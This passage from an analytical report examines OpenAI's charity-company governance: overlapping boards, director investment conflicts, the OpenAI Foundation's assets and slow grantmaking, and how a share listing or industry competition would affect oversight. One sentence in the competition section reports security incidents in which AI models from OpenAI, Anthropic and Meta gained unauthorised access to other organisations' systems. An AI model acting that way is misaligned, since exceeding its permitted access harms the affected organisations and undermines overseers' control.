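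His arrival may not satisfy the exact wording of the California agreement, which required that, within a year, at least one "current" director of the charity besides Kolter serve only on the charity's board. If "current" means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. That would have reduced the number of people serving on both boards, which adding an outsider does not. Delaware asked only for two directors outside the company's board, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that it met the requirement.

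Nine of the charity's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and six votes are enough to win. Four of the nine would have to leave the company's board before directors without a seat there had a majority at the charity. If all nine abstained in a dispute between the charity and the company, the other two would have to decide for the charity. The yearly training in dual duties is a modest safeguard, and the company's chief compliance officer is one of the trainers.

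Some overlap between the boards helps because a director who attends the company's meetings learns about problems that a separate board might never hear of. But Kolter, as an observer, receives the same papers as the company's directors and has no duty to its stockholders. OpenAI could extend that arrangement to more directors and keep most of the benefit.

Directors' personal investments create a different conflict. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreements, while Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. The mission-only rule does not cover ordinary purchases like these. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy does, but OpenAI has not published its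 details. Outsiders cannot check whether the deals were good ones or whether the directors concerned abstained.

### A rich charity with few staff

The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to its tax filing, making it the largest American charity by assets. It had begun that year with only $14 million on hand, according to *OpenAI Foundation* (Νιάκα, 2026).

Other estimates of the charity's wealth differ because they cover different assets and dates. The $130 billion announced in October 2025 covered only its 26% stake in the company. By the end of the year, that stake was worth $140.2 billion, which implies a company worth about $539 billion if the percentage had not changed. The restructuring also gave the charity rights to more shares, which account for the remaining $26.8 billion in the filing. Not For Private Gain's estimate of nearly $200 billion came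 in September 2026, after investors had bought shares at higher prices.

The rights are harder to value than the shares because the charity receives more shares from them only if the company's value reaches a set milestone. For example, a 30% chance of receiving shares worth $90 billion would be worth about $27 billion today, before discounting for the wait, but the charity would receive either the full $90 billion in shares or none. The reported breakdown gives no separate figure for the Class N shares, although control of the company could be worth a great deal to a buyer. In May 2026 a coalition of critics asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the charity's assets before any share listing, according to the Economic Security Project.

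The OpenAI Foundation's grants have grown quickly since 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million. The approved grants equal about 60 cents for every $100 it held at the end of 2025, up from 2.5 cents the year before. Its spending is therefore moving towards its charitable purpose, though from a very low base. Private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year. That rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, for which 5% would be more than $8 billion.

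Caution about selling shares is harder to defend at OpenAI's charity than at the Hershey Trust, whose control depends on its shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the charity could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the company's directors through its Class N shares. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year for ten years, it would keep about 60% of its current shares and the same control.

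Slow hiring better explains the low spending. The charity made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. They include experienced people such as Jacob Trefethen, who leads its health grants, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who leads its work on making society resilient to AI. As of September, it had no chief executive. A new charity needs time to spend billions well, so the low spending is not yet drift. The lack of a chief executive matters more for control of the company, since nobody at the charity has the full-time job of standing up to it.

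The charity could also drift from its mission by paying for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June the charity became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed through their businesses. The programme may deserve the money, but if OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid, the charity's grant saved the company's stockholders money.

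OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their shares involves a larger sum. If the company issued new shares, the charity's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%, and every other holder's stake would shrink by the same proportion. If the shares came from the charity alone, its stake would fall to 21%. As of September, OpenAI had not said which it intended.

OpenAI answers its critics partly by pointing to its charity's wealth. In January 2026 it said it was focused on empowering a charity that was "already one of the best resourced nonprofits ever", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). That description of the charity's assets is correct, but it does not answer the complaint about oversight, because the charity could give away billions and still leave the company unsupervised.

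### What a share listing would change

A public sale of shares would not by itself end the charity's control. Carlsberg, Hershey and Novo Nordisk have all listed their shares while charities controlled them. At OpenAI, the company would need the charity's written approval to weaken the Class N shares, and Bonta's office would get 21 days' notice. The agreement gives him no veto, so he would have to use those days to negotiate or sue. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would also survive a public sale. Those rights rest on a contract between two organisations whose boards share nine members.

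However, listing would make it easier for stockholders to sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit. They now need 2% of the shares to do so, which would be worth $20 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, the highest that Bracy mentions. After a listing, $2 million worth would be enough. Stockholders could sue to demand more attention to profit or to the mission, but funds that invest for profit would hold most of the shares. The directors' best defence would be to show that a disputed decision concerned safety, so they have good reason to define safety broadly.

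A market price would also immediately show the financial cost of a cautious decision. If the committee halted a release and shares in a $1 trillion company fell by 3%, stockholders would lose $30 billion, including $7.8 billion for the charity, which holds 26%. The company's directors are not allowed to weigh that loss in a safety decision. But a member of the committee might reason that $7.8 billion could pay for a lot of medical research, which also benefits humanity. The charity's wealth could therefore make its directors more reluctant to use its power. Selling some of the shares and investing the money elsewhere would reduce this conflict and pay for grants.

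### Whether competition explains more than the board

Much of what critics dislike at OpenAI also happens at companies that no charity controls. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compared OpenAI with Google, an ordinary for-profit company, and with Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a separate trust intended to protect its mission. Lévesque concludes that all three ultimately put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, largely because AI is expensive to develop.

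If companies with different structures behave alike, the make-up of OpenAI's board probably explains less than its critics think. The security incidents fit this pattern, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. Including Google in the comparison also helps to separate the effect of competition from that of a shortage of money, because Google can pay for much of its AI from existing profits. If it also puts money first, the need to attract investors cannot be the whole reason.

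Three companies are too few to settle the matter. They hire from the same pool of researchers and copy one another's products, so they might behave alike for reasons other than competition. Comparing their general direction could also hide differences in the particular decisions that OpenAI's safety committee can change, such as how long to delay a risky model.

Pusateri's defence, that every major laboratory faces the same problem, resembles Lévesque's argument. But if OpenAI behaves much like its rivals, it has a weaker case for raising so much money to keep AGI out of their hands.

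OpenAI's charter addresses competitive pressure by promising that the company will stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The agreements require OpenAI to keep the charter as a statement of its principles, and it remains on the company's website. OpenAI has said little about how it would carry out the promise or who would decide when it applies.

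Competition is a much weaker explanation for delays in keeping the promises that would cost almost nothing. OpenAI would not fall behind Google by publishing an annual report, appointing a chief executive for the charity or giving the safety committee a few full-time staff. These choices are within the directors' control, so they are better evidence of the board's priorities than how quickly OpenAI releases models. On that evidence, the directors have kept the charity's legal powers intact and built up its grantmaking, but have been slow to equip it to supervise the company.
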